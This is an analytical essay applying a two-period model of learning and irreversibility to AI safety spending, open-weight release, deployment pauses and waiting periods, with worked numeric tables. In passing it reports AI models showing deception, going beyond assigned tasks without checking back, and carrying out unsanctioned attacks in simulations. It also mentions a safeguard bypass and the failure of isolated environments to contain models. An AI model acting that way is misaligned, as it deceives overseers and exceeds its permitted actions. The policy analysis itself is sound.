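A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a system is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Launching a flawed system would be fatal with probability 60% today, 40% in one year and 10% in three years, the only possible launch dates. A successful launch is worth 100 today and loses 4 for each year of delay. Without a test, the expected value is 70 for launching now, 76.8 for launching in one year and 83.6 for launching in three years, so waiting three years is best. If a test after one year will reveal any flaw, a sound system can launch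 then and only a flawed one has to wait until year three. The test cuts the expected wait from three years to two, but launching today is not the best choice with or without it.

### Spending on safety before the risk is known

Safety spending is the counterpart of abatement. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a representative person should give up over the next decade to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. The best share of income, s, satisfies

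s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk from 1% more spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right side is 1.8%. In Jones's full baseline, the risk is 1%, at most half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

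Jones's model has a single spending decision and no information arriving later, so it can't show whether expecting to learn should change that figure. He varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, in which the best share averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero a third of the time. But each simulation finds the best spending for someone who already knows the true values, which might differ from the best spending for someone who has to choose before knowing them. For instance, if the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, someone who knows which it is should spend either nothing or 23.2% of GDP, an average of 11.6%. Someone who doesn't know should spend 15.8%.

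Adding a second decision to Jones's baseline gives a rough idea of how anticipated learning changes early spending. Suppose the risk is again either zero or 2% with even odds, spending is chosen separately for each half of the decade, and safety depends only on the total. Without learning, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP throughout. If people will discover the true risk at the halfway point, they should spend 5.4% in the first half, about two thirds less, and then nothing if the risk is zero or 33% if it is 2%.

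That case is extreme because it assumes complete learning and treats late spending as a perfect substitute for early spending. If a dollar spent in the second half does only half as much good, perhaps because research takes time to produce results, the best share to spend in the first half is 25% without learning and 19.4% with it. Learning then cuts the first-half share by only about a fifth. Its effect shrank in a similar way in the climate example when equipment became more expensive to build later.

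The productivity of safety research is itself unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to limit how long development takes. In Gan's scenario, research would have to cut the final system's risk by a factor of about 57. Under Gan's central assumption about research productivity, that would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even with every computer devoted to safety. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. "Learning" in this model means building up safety knowledge. The regulator commits to a rule before knowing how productive research is, and Gan doesn't compare this with a regulator who expects to find out and adjust.

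A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), comes closer to the question. It compares a regulator who must fix the division of computing power among safety research, capability research and customers before knowing how safety research works with one who already knows. Among the constant rules Gan tested, committing early loses little unless safety work also makes AI more capable. In that case, knowing the size of this effect changes which divisions the regulator can choose. The comparison measures the value of information, but not how the first allocation should change if the regulator expects to learn this halfway through.

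## Whether AI safety spending and AI deployment offset each other

The idea that two irreversibilities cancel has a counterpart for AI. Safety spending is wasted if AI systems turn out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait for evidence before spending, but an irreversible deployment may turn out to be dangerous, which is a reason to delay deployment. In the two-period climate example, the two effects offset exactly when r = (1 − p)s, and the same condition applies here once its terms are defined for AI.

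Restraint takes the place of abatement. It can mean withholding a model or paying for safety research, and it costs c in each of two periods. The technology is dangerous with probability p, and if it is, it does harm h in each period without restraint. If there is no restraint today, a share r of later harm becomes unavoidable. Restraint today makes a share s of later restraint costs unavoidable. The decision maker learns between the two periods whether the technology is dangerous.

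The learning effect depends only on how much later spending this year's decision commits. A one-year grant therefore has an s of 0, however large it is, while a ten-year lease on a laboratory has a high s. People can easily overestimate s by also counting this year's spending on safety research. That money can't be recovered, but this would be equally true if nobody expected to learn anything.

### Values for three decisions

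Nobody has measured r, s or p for AI, so all the values here are illustrative.

The first decision is whether to release open weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that publishes them can't recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. This suggests an r close to 1, say 0.95, though r might be as low as 0.5 if newer models soon made the copies obsolete or if defenders learned to protect themselves. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, so s might be 0.05. But s could be 0.3 if outside programmers built their products on a rival's model in the meantime and stayed with it.

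A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. It can then switch the model off, so r might be only 0.05. An r of 0.3 would allow for stolen weights, rivals training their own models on the outputs, and attacks that users have already carried out. Customers who leave during a delay may return quickly (s of 0.1) or stay with a competitor (s of 0.5). The higher figure is more plausible for the company than for society, since business that moves to a rival isn't lost to society.

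For safety research, r depends on how long results take. It might be 0.1 if a developer could buy the same results as soon as it knew it needed them, and 0.6 if results take years, because skipping research today would then leave later systems unprotected. The value of s might be 0.05 if the spending goes to short grants and computing power that can be reassigned, and 0.4 if it goes to permanent staff and long contracts.

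In the table, h = 100 and p = 0.2, so without learning, restraint is worthwhile if it costs less than 20 per period. Each decision has one row with a low r and a high s, and one with a high r and a low s.

| Decision | r | s | Highest worthwhile cost of restraint today, with learning | Learning favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 24.2 | Withholding |
| Open weights | 0.95 | 0.05 | 32.3 | Withholding |
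| Model on the company's servers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 15.0 | Releasing |
| Model on the company's servers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 24.1 | Withholding |
| Safety research | 0.1 | 0.4 | 16.7 | Waiting to fund it |
| Safety research | 0.6 | 0.05 | 30.8 | Funding it now |

The second row needs a different formula. Once the weights are out, restraint after bad news would prevent only 5 of the 100 units of harm, so it isn't worthwhile. A release then causes 2h of harm if the model is dangerous, and the threshold becomes 2ph/(1 + p + (1 − p)s). Even with r = 1 and s = 0, the threshold is only 33.3, two thirds above the threshold without learning.

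If r is larger than s, the prospect of learning favours restraint whatever p is, because (1 − p)s is always smaller than s. This is true of both open-weight rows, so the open-weight decision is the only one of the three whose direction is the same for all values in the ranges. If s is larger than r, learning favours restraint only when p is above 1 − r/s.

The two sides almost cancel near that line. With r = 0.15 and s = 0.2, plausible mid-range values for a model that can be switched off, the line is at p = 0.25. Learning lowers the threshold from 5 to 4.8 at p = 0.05 and from 20 to 19.8 at p = 0.2, but raises it from 50 to 52.3 at p = 0.5. So learning about AI could have the small effect that the popular explanation describes, but only for some decisions and only by coincidence.

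Evidence about AI is also unlikely to settle the matter between one decision and the next. Suppose the news will only move p from 0.2 to either 0.05 or 0.35, with even odds. The threshold in the second open-weight row is then 24.6 instead of 32.3. If the news will move p only to 0.15 or 0.25, the threshold is 21.3. Weak evidence still has some value here because, with a low s, little is lost by ceasing to withhold.

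### Withdrawing a model and shelving one

Two events in 2026 give some idea of r and s for models on a company's servers. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026) explains that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that competitors' models had it too. Fable 5 returned 18 days later, while the more powerful Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had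 approved.

A company can therefore withdraw a model worldwide almost at once, which it could not do with published weights. But Anthropic had launched these models only days earlier, so few customers had probably come to rely on them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would be harder. Switching a model off also does nothing about software flaws that users have already found with it. The episode is good evidence that r is low soon after launch, but weak evidence that it stays low.

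The other event cost its developer more. OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, so it will still benefit from much of what it spent on training. However, it may have lost some customers for good, and nobody yet knows how many.

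OpenAI shelved the model in response to bad news, so that decision isn't itself a learning effect. The learning effect concerns what OpenAI did before it had the test results, such as how widely it used the model internally and how firmly it promised an October launch. The case does show that a developer can get useful evidence without releasing a model, but such evidence doesn't always come in time. The day before Jackson wrote, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model already on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than its predecessors.

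### How much time a delay buys

In the climate models, a decade of waiting changes the stock of carbon by a few percent. AI changes much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every four months in METR's original data. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If the length kept doubling every four months for two years, it would grow 64-fold. By the time a two-year study showed that today's models are safe, few people would still be using them.

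The trend mostly reflects tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Still, a decision maker waiting for evidence about AI is in a different position from one waiting for evidence about a fixed technology.

Anthropic has tried to slow the pace slightly. It has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six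 weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, far less than six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to more capable models goes on.

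The forecasters expect more from another measure in the same essay, a waiting period during which a company doesn't use a new model to develop its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results using the same group's model, so the two sets of figures in the table aren't independent. Both sets are based on waiting periods that apply to successive new models.

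| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Not modelled |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automated AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Automated AI research about 2 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

A delay helps people learn only if evidence keeps accumulating while the danger doesn't grow. By Lifland's figures, the pretraining delay gives outsiders only two or three more days of evidence before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it gives Anthropic's security staff the full six weeks before the next model starts training. The delay is therefore better understood as time to make a model safer than as a wait for evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the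 company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, so the delay does share one feature with waiting for evidence.

### Whether early safety work makes later work cheaper

The offset condition describes only two links between the periods. Other links are worth looking for because, according to Webster's proposition, learning matters only if today's choice changes the marginal cost of tomorrow's choice.

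Some early safety work makes later work cheaper. In July 2026 OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI learned from it that isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models. The company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. It can apply this monitoring system to its next model for less than a new one would cost.

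That doesn't settle whether anticipated learning raises or lowers optimal safety spending today. Suppose a safety measure prevents harm of 100 if the technology is dangerous, and will cost 30 later, or 15 if a developer does preparatory work today. The table shows the most that is worth spending on the preparation.

| Probability of danger | Value of preparing, no learning | Value of preparing, learning |
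|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 |

At a probability of 10%, preparation helps only a developer that expects news, as with the training for power plant builders. At 50%, both developers may need it, but the one that expects news will skip it half the time, so it gains less from a lower price. The two columns are equal at about 18%. Learning therefore strengthens the case for preparing against dangers that seem too unlikely to justify restraint today, and weakens it for dangers that already seem likely.

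Other safety work replaces later work instead of making it cheaper. If a lab solves a problem this year, it won't have to solve it next year. In the split version of Jones's spending model, early work also replaced later work, and the prospect of learning cut early spending by two thirds.

Future AI systems might do safety research more cheaply, which would be another reason to put it off. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful to its staff supports his doubts about the parts of safety research that depend on judgement. It is weaker evidence about parts with checkable answers, such as finding flaws in code.

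### Whether deployment makes later restraint more expensive

A company or government that has come to rely on a model will find it costly to give up. Suppose that withdrawing a widely used model after bad news costs an extra w. Restraint today is then worthwhile if

c(1 + (1 − p)s) < ph(1 + r + w/h).

Dependence has the same effect as additional locked-in harm, and the two sides offset each other when r + w/h = (1 − p)s. In the table's first row for a model on the company's servers, where learning favoured release, w would have to be 35 for them to offset, about a third of the harm a dangerous model would do in one period. That seems too high for a chatbot that has been on sale for a week, but not for software that runs a large share of an economy.

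Competition also makes it harder for a company to hold back, but much of that pressure doesn't depend on the company's own earlier deployments. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

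Rivals also make a company's restraint less effective. If restraint prevents only half the harm because others will cause the rest, the threshold halves both with and without learning. In the second row for a model on the company's servers, the figures fall from 20 and 24.1 to about 10 and 12. The argument that a company can't stop alone may be right, but it applies equally whether or not the company expects further evidence.

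A less visible link is the companies' internal use of AI, since each model helps to build the next one. METR, whose staff had access to internal data, estimates how much this speeds up progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the central figures given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

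Webster found that climate models lacked links that were both strong and uncertain, and this one appears to be both. If the true figure is near 3, a company that has already used several generations of models in its research will have much less time left to respond than one that held them back. Switching off a model doesn't undo the research it has already sped up, which resembles a high r even if the model never leaves the company's servers. A waiting period is meant to weaken this link. No one has yet included the link in a model that compares decisions with and without learning, so its effect on today's best policy is unknown.

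### Evidence that arrives only if someone pays for it

Like most climate models, the offset condition assumes that news arrives regardless of what the decision maker does. For AI, much of the evidence comes from safety work. OpenAI found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra by running tests, and METR produced its estimate through a months-long investigation.

If safety research is the only source of news, a decision maker who funds none cannot expect to learn anything, so the value of the information is one of the benefits of the research. In the earlier case with r = 0.15 and s = 0.2, if restraint costs 20 and p is 0.2, the best plan has an expected cost of 40 without news and 27 with complete news. A test that reveals the truth is therefore worth up to 13, even though the prospect of that news barely affects the decision whether to deploy today.

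The argument that safety spending should wait for evidence because it may be wasted does not work for spending that produces the evidence. It is stronger for spending on protection, such as hardening power grids against an attack that may never come.

Restraint in AI development can also stop the collection of evidence about its risks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking skills in a coming model as a second cause for concern. While evaluation was paused, nobody could learn more from it about those skills. The pause was probably sensible, since the tests themselves had become risky, but a climate policy can cut emissions without stopping temperature measurements. Gans's argument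 for early adoption similarly relies on harms that appear only in use. However, neither the Hugging Face incident nor the Astra tests required a public release, so they support learning by running models under supervision more than by selling them.

Evidence can also fail to reach the people who need it. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a government relying on the public version has less evidence than the company does. METR says some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would not have settled much anyway.

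### The argument for acting once the evidence is in

Prominent AI developers now tend to say that companies should keep building, with safeguards, and stop if the evidence turns bad. Few say that governments should do nothing until the risks are proven. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, likewise write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI while limiting how far it surpasses people. They propose that developers show their safeguards are adequate at each new threshold before going further.

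In the two-period example, this means deploying now and restraining after bad news. This plan is right if r is low, restraint is expensive, and the bad news will be clear enough to act on. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example supporting it, because OpenAI got bad news before release and acted on it.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks we may learn of the danger too late. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver has to stop, not slow to 50. Slowing down helps only if the driver will see the edge in time to brake. Otherwise, the prospect of learning is valuable only to a driver who stops and waits for the fog to lift. Häggström assumes that visibility is close to zero. Tests that caught deception before a launch suggest that it is better than that for today's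 models, though they provide little evidence about models capable enough to conceal what they do.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a plan to stop after bad news depends on people recognising the news as bad while they have strong reasons not to. Jackson worries about those reasons too. He approves of OpenAI's decision on Astra but objects that a private company made it, because its rivals have every incentive to decide otherwise.

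### The argument for restraint before the evidence

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would want companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to do it with confidence.

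This argument is mostly about needing time to make AI safer, not about learning, but the speed of recent news gives it some extra support. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their forecasts moved by more than a year within days, and governments take far longer than that to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. If responding takes longer than the time remaining, a decision maker has to act on what it believes now.

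Sceptics can also cite the same episode. Forecasts that move that far on one report could move back on the next, and a country that had already halted its AI industry would then have lost a great deal for nothing. The strength of this sunk-cost argument depends on s, that is, on how quickly an industry could restart. OpenAI's plan to reuse Astra's base model suggests that short pauses waste little. A pause of several years would waste more, because researchers would find other work and the chips would become outdated.

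People inside the companies mainly reply by pointing to their rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, the careful company makes the world less safe by stopping alone. This only partly answers Lifland, who wants a negotiated slowdown and would abandon the pause if China refused. It is a stronger reply to anyone who wants a single company to stop regardless of what the others do.

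*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, so that the option exists if people need it. This is a narrower request than a pause. In the earlier table, the prospect of learning made this kind of preparation more valuable when the danger seemed too unlikely to justify restraint today. People who already want a pause would need the same tools to enforce one. The request therefore depends less than most on who is right about p, although it assumes that governments can build the tools before they are needed.
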